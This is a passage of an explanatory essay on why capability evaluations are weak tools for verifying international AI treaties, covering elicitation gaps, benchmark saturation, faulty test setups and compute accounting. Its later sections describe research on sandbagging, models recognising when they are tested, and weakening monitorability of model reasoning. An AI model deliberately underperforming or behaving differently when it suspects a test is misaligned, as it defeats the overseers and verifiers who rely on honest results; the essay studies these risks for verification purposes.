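# Critiques of capability evaluations as tools for verifying international AI agreements

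## How an evaluation would check a treaty, and why it was proposed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. AI companies run such tests on their own models, and some researchers have proposed that states use them on each other's models to check compliance with an international agreement that limits AI. This would be a form of verification, which is any process one party to an agreement uses to check whether another is complying. Critics say that the tests are too immature, that the results depend on the tester's skill at getting a model to show its abilities, and that testers would need more access than a rival state is likely to grant.

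States often refuse high-stakes agreements that they cannot check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that states spent decades working out how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention and did not agree to it until they had. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them. A state that sees advanced AI as a source of military power will probably worry more about covert violations.

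### From the treaty's wording to a verdict

To illustrate how the checking would work, suppose two rival states agree not to build or run any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The worry has some basis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July 2026, and that calls for independent safety evaluations have grown more urgent since. In this example, the tested state is the one whose model is examined, and the verifying state is the one the result has to convince. Under a mutual agreement, each state takes both roles.

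The negotiators first have to turn "serious cyberattacks on its own" into a capability limit, meaning a level of ability that no model may exceed. They have to specify what kind of network the model attacks, how well defended it is, whether a human may give hints, how much computation the model may use, and how often it must succeed to count as capable. Suppose they settle on a set of mock company networks and a fixed amount of computation per attempt, and forbid any model that can take control of more than 10% of the networks without human help.

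The tested state then hands over a model's weights, or gives controlled access to them, along with the software around them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They improve their prompts, supply hacking tools, allow more computation or more attempts, and perhaps train the model further on similar tasks. Then they count the successes. If the model takes over nine of 40 networks, it scores 22.5% and the verifying state infers a breach. If it takes over none, the evaluation has found no forbidden ability, which is called a clean result, and the verifying state is supposed to infer compliance.

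*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets three conditions for such a test to work between states. The tested model must be the one that the state actually trained or uses. The tested state must be able to keep its model weights secret, and the other side must be able to keep its test questions secret. The test must also measure what its designers intended. Scher and Thiergart regard the first two conditions as mostly narrow technical problems and the last as a long scientific project.

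A successful attack puts a lower bound on the model's ability, but the verifying state needs an upper bound to show that the model is within the treaty limit. Let $a$ be the success rate that the best possible elicitation would reach within the treaty's budget, $s$ the rate the testers measured, and $L$ the limit. Apart from chance, $s \le a$. So if $s > L$, then $a > L$, and the tested state is in breach. If $s < L$, the result is clean, but $a$ may still be on either side of $L$. To infer compliance, the verifying state has to justify a margin $m$ such that $a \le s + m$, and $s + m$ must be below $L$.

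Sampling error accounts for only part of that margin. If the model fails on all 40 networks, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on networks of that kind is below about 7%, which is under the limit. But that figure holds only for the prompts and tools the team used. A more skilled team might get a 30% success rate from the same weights, and the first team would not discover this by repeating its own procedure.

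Harack and colleagues point to the same asymmetry between states. A state can show that it has an ability by using it, much as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. Showing that it lacks an ability may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. Incentives make this harder, because a state under a capability limit would want a low score, whereas a company selling a product would want a high one.

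### The case for testing

The main argument for evaluations is that they measure what the treaty is about, which is a model's abilities. Scher and Thiergart call them a more direct measure of progress in AI capabilities than compute thresholds, which cap the computation used to train a model. Evaluations can also cover models that already exist, which a cap on future training does not affect.

Scher and Thiergart also have in mind a race in which each side has reason to hurry as long as it suspects the other of hurrying. They think that evaluating another country's systems could build trust that all parties are keeping to an agreement to move slowly. This use may be less demanding than policing a fixed limit. States would mostly care about the change from one round to the next, so if one team applies the same methods to each new model, a constant error in the scores does little harm. However,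 a state that wanted to hide a sudden advance would have a strong reason to make the error vary between rounds.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model shows some dangerous ability, it will take certain precautions before going further. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that companies were already making development and deployment decisions this way. The cyber treaty could take the same form, with a model's owner agreeing to stop running it if it crosses the 10% line. But Scher and Thiergart observe that even when outsiders test a company's model, they rely almost entirely on trust that the developer is not working against them. A treaty between rivals has to assume that the developer may be.

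Both of the most likely parties at least have people who know how to test models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, mentions that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, described the results as similar to his own firm's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), the think tank where Singer works, describes a Chinese system that requires models to be registered and tested. This is domestic regulation, and a government can compel its own companies in ways that a foreign inspector cannot, so the system is better evidence that China can test models than that it would accept foreign inspection.

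### Counting computation instead

The main alternative is compute controls, which limit AI chips or the amount of computation used in training. Inspectors check these limits by tracking the hardware and its use. Under this version of the cyber treaty, the parties would agree that neither side may train a model with more than a certain number of operations, instead of using mock networks. They would expect smaller models to be poor attackers.

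Scher and Thiergart describe a process in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips are not moved. The inspectors rule out facilities that could not support a large training run. The other facilities keep a register of what their chips do, and the verifying state re-runs a sample of the registered jobs on hardware that both sides trust. It then subtracts the chip-hours with a confirmed and permitted use from the total that a facility could have supplied, and checks whether enough remain for a forbidden run. Declared totals can be too low because chips often repeat operations to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of $10^{25}$ operations when the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

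In one variant, inspectors could restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of, say, 128 chips, without seeing anyone's code. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model together.

Chips suit this kind of accounting because they are physical objects that come out of a narrow supply chain. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware the easiest of AI's inputs to govern. The other inputs are data, algorithms and the people who work on them, which are all hard to count and easy to hide. They also note that a known, finite stock of chips makes it easier to prove that something isn't happening. The more of the stock the tested state can account for, the less it has left for anything secret. Compute accounting therefore provides an upper bound on computation,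 while a capability test alone provides no upper bound. But the cyber treaty exists because of what models can do, not how much computation a state has. Compute accounting also fails if a state is making chips in secret, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge.

Better algorithms also let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, so a threshold that keeps out dangerous cyber models when the treaty is signed may let them through a few years later. Distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, makes the computation itself harder to count. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which would force inspectors to watch fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which developers can split up training with hardly any loss of efficiency. AI Frontiers' *An International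 AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide by working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioning them and examining the equipment. That seems right for the sites that inspectors know about.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, opens another gap. The weaker model can gain abilities that its own training computation would not have produced, because it benefits from the computation someone else used to train the stronger model. A cap on training operations would miss this unless it somehow counted part of the stronger model's training toward the weaker model's total. The practice has already caused a diplomatic dispute. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns"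 to distil American models, and that China rejected the accusation as groundless.

The two methods fail in different places, so it makes sense to combine them. Harack and colleagues suggest three pieces that could work well together. Before training, the verifying state examines the plan, including the data and the algorithm. After training, it receives a "proof of training", evidence that the declared plan produced this model. Evaluations then "can (attempt to) prove" that the model has or lacks certain abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Scher and Thiergart, is a research organisation that wants AI development halted. Its *Summary* of their paper likewise presents evaluation as something states may want "separately or in addition to" limits on training.

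In a combined scheme, compute would be the natural first filter. Chip accounting would identify the few training runs large enough to cause concern, and testers would concentrate on the models those runs produced. Under the cyber treaty, they would not have to examine every small model in the country. But a small distilled model could then go untested, so the size that triggers a test would have to be well below the size the treaty forbids. Starting with compute may have another advantage. MIRI suggests that evaluations, which in 2026 still lag behind what models can do, might catch up if an agreement slowed progress.

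*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a method that relies on counting computation alone. AI companies would log all their workloads in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), sort them by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it.

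The scheme is for companies, and a treaty version would need much tougher auditing. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. The scheme relies on someone deciding which experiments count as capabilities work, not on measuring what a model can do. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply, and misclassifying it is among the attacks that worry them most.

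### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are still far from a treaty that would need such checks. Their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The idea of a new dialogue came up when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, but they did not formalise it.

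Singer had urged the two sides to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, while withholding information such as their techniques for prompting models to disclose sensitive data and the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields like biology. These precautions are sensible for a first conversation, but they would also exclude part of what two states would need to agree on a shared test.

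In September the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on 25 September, however, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

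Evaluations became a modest part of the official US-China agenda in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

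None of these reported commitments sets a capability limit or lets one state test the other's models, so the two leading AI powers have no known agreement in force that relies on evaluations for verification. Under an exchange of best practices, each country would still test its own models. Compute controls are not ready either, according to Harack and colleagues, who judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

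## Whether the tests are mature enough to carry a treaty

States can exchange best practices without relying on any particular score, but under a treaty, scores would determine whether they had complied. In the cyber treaty, a model scoring 12% instead of 9% would put a state in breach. Critics therefore argue that a treaty test must measure the ability that the parties agreed to limit, produce the same result for different testers, and continue to do both for years. They say current tests do not reliably meet these conditions.

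*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses the standard terms for the first two. Validity is how accurately a test measures what its designers meant it to measure, and reliability is how consistent its results are when someone repeats it under similar conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group of 96 experts behind the report, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China.

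### Early warnings from people who run the tests

Much of the evidence for the immaturity argument comes from organisations that build evaluations. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's difficulties in testing its own models, including with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Relabelling the answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Laboratories also ran the test differently, and some used methods known to raise scores, such as letting the model reason step by step. If an equally trivial choice moved a score in the cyber treaty by five points, the change would equal half of the 10% limit.

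Anthropic got misleading scores from a test of social bias, on which 0 means no bias. Some of its models scored 0 because they weren't answering the questions. The team was pleased with the scores until a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering at all. Similarly, if a faulty connection kept a model from reaching the mock networks in the cyber treaty's test, the model would take over none of them, and the result would look the same as compliance. Testers could catch this by including a few networks that any recent model can break into.

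A comparison between models can still be unfair when every model takes an identical test. Stanford University's HELM project prompted models from different developers in the same way, but it did not use the text format that Anthropic had trained its Claude models to expect. Anthropic thought the results gave a misleading impression of Claude. Two rival states would have to decide whether a fair test uses the same prompts for both sides' models or the prompts that suit each model best.

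Anthropic also asked outside specialists to red-team its models for national-security dangers, which meant acting as adversaries and searching for harmful behaviour. It called this work "more art than science" because nobody had standardised the process.

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the whole field. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, quotes a 2023 paper in which subtle changes to prompt formatting moved the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are now long out of date, and an agent that spends hours attacking a network can probably recover from an oddly formatted instruction better than a model that has one chance to pick an answer. But the verifying state would want evidence that someone had tested how much formatting affects the agent's results.

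Apollo thought that tests for dangerous abilities in language models were still very young, and that only a mature field is "ready for law". It describes three stages in a field's growth, using aviation as an example. In the nascent stage, at the start of the 20th century, pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably. In the maturation stage, from about 1920 to 1950, companies, governments and researchers began to agree on basic standards. In the mature stage, after about 1960, regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistical analysis.

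Aviation shows that states can build a shared institution before standards are finished. Apollo notes that they set up the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944, well before the field reached its mature stage. However, those states all wanted planes to stay in the air, whereas a state under a treaty's capability limit might be happy with a bad test.

According to Apollo, evaluators in a mature field could say precisely what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether the result holds under different conditions. They would get consistent results when they reran the test. They could also give a statistical guarantee, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome in normal use, and say how well today's results predict the behaviour of future systems. Coverage may be the hardest of these to achieve for the cyber treaty, because 40 mock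 networks have to represent every network that a state might want to protect.

Neither post is about treaties. Anthropic was writing for people who design AI policy, and Apollo was thinking of company decisions and domestic law. Both wanted to improve evaluations rather than abandon them. Anthropic asked governments to fund a few high-quality tests instead of many poor ones, and cited the US government's independent testing of facial recognition systems as a model. That their criticisms also apply to treaties is a fairly safe inference. Apollo worried that companies would challenge test results in court, and a rival state would have at least as much reason to dispute them.

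### The evaluation gap

Evaluators have improved their methods since then, but the basic complaint still applies. The 2025 report found "no fully validated, systematic approaches" to assessing how severe and how likely AI harms are. A treaty could work with less, because estimating harm means guessing how millions of people will use a system, while a capability limit only concerns what the system can do. But someone still has to choose tasks that represent the feared ability, and they can choose badly. Bengio gives the example of a language model that can pass the bar exam without being able to write an effective legal brief.

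Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the report, call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They trace it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring, do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to test. For example, a model may find a shortcut to the right multiple-choice answer, or may have seen the questions in training. Second, good benchmark scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail.

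Only part of this applies to a treaty. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, although their benchmark scores barely changed. This finding concerns how models tend to behave, which a capability limit does not cover. The failure of tests to measure the intended ability does apply, as does the difficulty of proving that a system lacks a dangerous ability, which Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge.

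The gap can also lead to false accusations. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests in controlled settings often overstate how useful a system is in practice. If the mock networks were easier to attack than real ones, a state could breach the treaty with a model that poses little danger to real networks.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still question whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. A treaty could standardize all of these except who is on the team.

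### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum, so it no longer separates them well. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Suppose two states had agreed in July 2025 to forbid any model that scored above 50% on Tier 4. The limit would have been ten times the best score at the time, and at least one American company would have far exceeded it within 14 months. In one sense the test would have worked, since it would have detected the breach. A test used to enforce a limit only has to distinguish between models near that limit, so it doesn't matter if every model far above it gets full marks.

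Saturation is more damaging while states are still negotiating. If the talks take three years, models on both sides may beat the chosen test before anyone signs, and the parties would then have to withdraw existing models or start again with a harder test. Saturation would also undermine the looser use that Scher and Thiergart had in mind, because a saturated test can't show further change from one round to the next.

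Cyber tests have also become outdated quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that a model had completed one, a small and weakly defended network, for the first time. It then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. This range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

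OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the results jumped from complete failure to complete success. This range alone would have given the parties to a treaty no warning that a model was approaching the limit. A set of networks graded from easy to hard would be more informative.

Replacing an old test can also change whether a model complies with a treaty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, compares two versions of ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. If a treaty had set the limit at 50%, the model would exceed it on the original version but not on the rebuilt one, so the parties could not simply keep the same limit when they replaced the test.

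### Wrong answer keys and faulty setups

Even a test made of unpublished problems can give the wrong score. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 such problems from theoretical physics research, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The disputed answers all proved correct once the solutions were fixed, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

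If a treaty had forbidden scores above 90% on this test, four such errors would have been enough to make a clear breach look like compliance. The risk grows as models become more capable than the people who write the answer keys. Cyber tests are less vulnerable because testers can see whether a model has taken control of a network even if they didn't know beforehand how to do it.

Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they wrote the marking key to accept the agents' different choices. That is reasonable among physicists, but rival states could dispute whether an answer based on such a choice counts.

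Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and one result shows how unreliable a single run can be. GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, solved 21 problems when it could search the web and 26 when it could not. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems in which the agent with web access made an early sign error that spoiled later answers. GLM would have stayed under a 50% limit with web access and exceeded it without.

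AISI's success rate on Zero Energy looks statistically stronger. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model solved the range in all 12 runs. By the same reasoning that gave the 7% figure for 40 failures, this puts its success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start through extra access to the network. Because the error was present in every run, repeating the test did not correct for it.

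Under a treaty, the tested state would surely demand a new test on a corrected network, so the parties would need to agree in advance whether the first result stands in the meantime. AISI disclosed the mistake itself, as an inspector should. But a tested state has an incentive to look for errors that raise its score and no incentive to report errors that lower it. The verifying state would have to find the second kind on its own, as Anthropic did with its bias test.

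What Zero Energy measures is also open to dispute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that its ranges lacked features of well-defended real networks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the Zero Energy simulation. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a network without human help, but weaker evidence that it could successfully attack a company that is actively defending itself.

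Two competent testers can also leave different impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model broke into the most secure range every time. The tests were different, so both findings can be correct. But if a treaty banned models that can break into "hardened" networks without specifying further, a state accused on the basis of AISI's finding would cite Irregular's in its defense.

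Limits in use today rely on words of this kind. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A company can use its own judgement to apply that wording to its models, but two rivals would need to agree on how many systems count as "many" and what makes a system hardened.

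### What would make a test good enough

One reply is that a treaty could impose statistical standards. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to state how confident they are that a model is above a threshold, and the calculation is easy if the mock networks are a fair sample of the networks that matter. Suppose the cyber treaty requires 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 10%. With 40 networks, the model would have to fail on all of them to pass, since a single success leaves open a true rate of about 11%. A model that would succeed on 5% of such networks complies with the treaty but would fail this test 87% of the time. With 120 networks, it could take control of six and still pass.

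The computation should be affordable. Thesis9 puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at an estimated $50. But a larger sample would not correct a setup error or make up for weak elicitation. Building the tests takes more effort than running them. The bias test that misled Anthropic took eight people six months to develop, and expert-built networks are unlikely to be easier to build.

Another reply is that national institutes could test models together, so that neither side has to take the other's methods on trust. The American and British institutes have done this, and Bengio mentions their joint technical report on testing a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This is a useful precedent for shared methods, but the two governments are allies and the developer was cooperating. Rivals could start with an easier step, in which each side runs the same test on the same openly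 available model and they compare scores. This would show whether their testers get the same answer without exposing either side's secret models.

Standardisation is further along for companies than for states. Bengio and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the second version of China's AI safety governance framework and a G7 reporting scheme as signs of a trend towards more standard approaches. But they describe standardisation as limited and "evaluation science" as only emerging. Their evidence ends in December 2025. The cases from late 2026 show that testers have become more open about their mistakes. They also show that a prominent evaluation could still rely on a single run, and that the hardest range at a leading government institute could still contain a serious setup error.

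A third reply avoids some of these problems by making the treaty narrower. As in the cyber treaty, the parties would forbid a stated score on an agreed test rather than "dangerous cyber capability" in general. Nobody could then argue about what "hardened" means. But the treaty would restrict only what the test measures, so a state could work on attacks that the test leaves out.

A narrow test would also need regular replacement, and the two ExploitBench scores show why it matters how the parties replace it. To keep the limit in the same place, they could run the old and new versions on the same older models and choose a new limit that leaves each model on the same side as before. They would also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. Keeping the old test in force would probably be better than having none, at least until its questions leak or its attacks no longer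 resemble the ones that states fear.

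## Why a clean result does not show that an ability is absent

Even if the parties to the cyber treaty solved these problems and agreed on 120 realistic networks with no setup errors, a clean result would not show whether a better team could have got the model to do more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing cannot remove this doubt as long as testers judge a model only by its observed behaviour. They were writing about regulation and safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe), but their argument also applies to a treaty that limits capabilities, because such a limit requires someone to show what a model cannot do.

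It has four steps:

1. If a model completes a task, it has the ability to do so.
2. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have elicited it badly.
3. Testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was as good as it could be.
4. So tests give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

A model that does poorly on a test may do much better when it is given better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case involving CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that includes programs with buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write more data into a block of memory than it can hold. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of these flaws. With better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

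The figures come from Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team. They are average scores with partial credit, so "exploited 5%" is slightly imprecise. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 in Meta's paper. With Project Zero's software, Naptime, it averaged 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. Meta's test had given the model a file of code and required an answer with no accompanying reasoning. Naptime let it reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Extra attempts helped much less without these tools. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, the model reached only 0.20, all from partial credit.

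The same post gives an example of the third step. Naptime's prompt didn't mention that the models had to exploit a flaw. Glazunov and Brand, security specialists who had spent about a year on their tools, read through the attempts and suspected that this omission was holding back the smaller models. When they added a sentence that spelled out the task, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They could not have learned from the score of 0.26 that a sentence was missing.

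Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from what it sees during a task. A model that barely fails at each part of an attack might learn what it lacks while attempting the whole, so testers can't rule out the whole attack by testing the parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concedes the third step. It says that testers will always have some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

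### How large the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score $s$ and the best achievable score $a$. Nobody can observe $a$, so researchers compare weaker elicitation methods with stronger ones, which gives a lower bound on the gap.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a set of software-repair tasks with a simple scaffold. With the best public scaffold, the same model scored 62.2%. Part of the difference came from tailoring, since the top scaffolds often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. But a state preparing an attack would also tailor its software.

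Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might need less of this help, though they called the prediction very uncertain. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, similarly predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, and tested this by running five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The results did not support the prediction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 14 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 28 after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of this gap. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only about six points, so a verifying state could not assume that a gap measured on one model holds for the next.

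A model's score also depends on how much computation it can use during the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last's.

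McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score. This would help a verifying state, since a curve still rising at the end of the test is a clear warning that the testers have not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model can do no better, or that a time limit or poor management of the model's working memory held it back.

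### What a clean result is worth

None of this makes a clean result worthless. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure to find an ability is not strong evidence of absence "on its own", and how strong it is depends on how often the testers would catch a model that really is over the limit. Call this detection probability $d$. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifying state assigned to a breach before the test, and assume that the test never flags a compliant model. After a clean result, the probability of a breach is

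$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+1-p}$$

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models and 300 of them are over the limit, so $p$ is 30%. If $d$ is 60%, the inspectors catch 180 and miss 120. The 700 compliant models also get clean results, so 120 of the 820 clean results, or about 15%, are for models over the limit.

| Detection probability $d$ | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 60% | 15% |
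| 20% | 26% |

How much a clean result shows depends on how often the test detects the ability when it is present. Suppose a verifying state initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, and the test gives no false positives. If the test detects the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%, which would settle the matter for most purposes. If the detection rate is 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26%, so the state has learned almost nothing.

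Nobody knows $d$. The verifying state could estimate it by giving its inspectors some models that it knows to be over the limit and counting how many they catch. This test would be well worth doing, but it would only measure how well the inspectors detect the kinds of concealment their own colleagues thought of.

A second inspection team would help if it tended to miss different breaches from the first. Two independent teams that each catch 60% of breaches would together catch 84%, which would cut the 15% to about 6%. Teams that rely on the same published methods will probably miss many of the same breaches, so a second clean result would add little evidence.

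The tested state can also lower $d$, the probability that inspectors would detect a breach, and it has a reason to do so if it is cheating. A government that believes inspectors would miss a breach also has less to fear from committing one. The verifying state should therefore raise $p$, its estimate of the probability of a breach, when it doubts that inspectors would detect one.

### Why testers might miss an ability

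Testers can miss an ability even if nobody is hiding it, because they lack skill, time or computation. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with large resources and specialist staff. They add that outsiders can't easily judge how capable such a state is, because the information is secret. An inspection team would face this problem whenever it tested a model that a government's cyber specialists had worked on for months.

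A developer might also arrange for its model to underperform, which is one form of sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have. A second team tried to identify which ones. In the first round, it could examine the models but not train them, and after 160 person-hours it had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. In a second round, it could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

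The contest is a fair approximation of what a dishonest developer might do, since the first team deliberately altered the models to fool the second. But it was small, and all the sandbagging models came from one base model. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate a general detection rate from it. Those trying to defeat a treaty's verification would also have more money and time than the first team had. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements between states, assume that such attempts will come from well-resourced governments.

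The false accusations matter too, because the formula above assumed there would be none. A test that flags honest and dishonest models alike gives the verifying state no information. The cyber treaty avoids much of this problem by forbidding an ability instead of concealment. Inspectors would have to make a model take over networks, but they would not have to decide whether it was holding back. A model that takes over networks has the ability, whatever its developer intended.

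Underperformance can also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention that a developer may try to remove a dangerous ability from a model but only suppress it. This seems quite likely under a treaty, where a state with a model over the limit would be told to bring it back under. The state might sincerely believe it had complied, and the model would get a clean result until someone found a way to restore the ability.

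Finally, a model might underperform on its own initiative. To do this only during tests, it would first have to recognise that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and current models often show it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model tends to behave.

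That figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding any abilities. It comes from tests of behaviour, and a model can suspect a test and still try its best. There is less evidence on how this suspicion affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in which reviewers used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

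For a treaty, the safe assumption is that the model will recognize that it is being tested. Mock company networks with nobody working on them look like a test, and making them more realistic would help only up to a point. The verifying state needs evidence about whether models try less hard when they suspect a capability test, and the alignment figures do not provide it.

One safeguard is to read the reasoning that models write as they work. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by models of that time. AISI now reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitoring would also have done little to catch the models in the contest, because the developer had trained them to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it.

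### Abilities gained after the test

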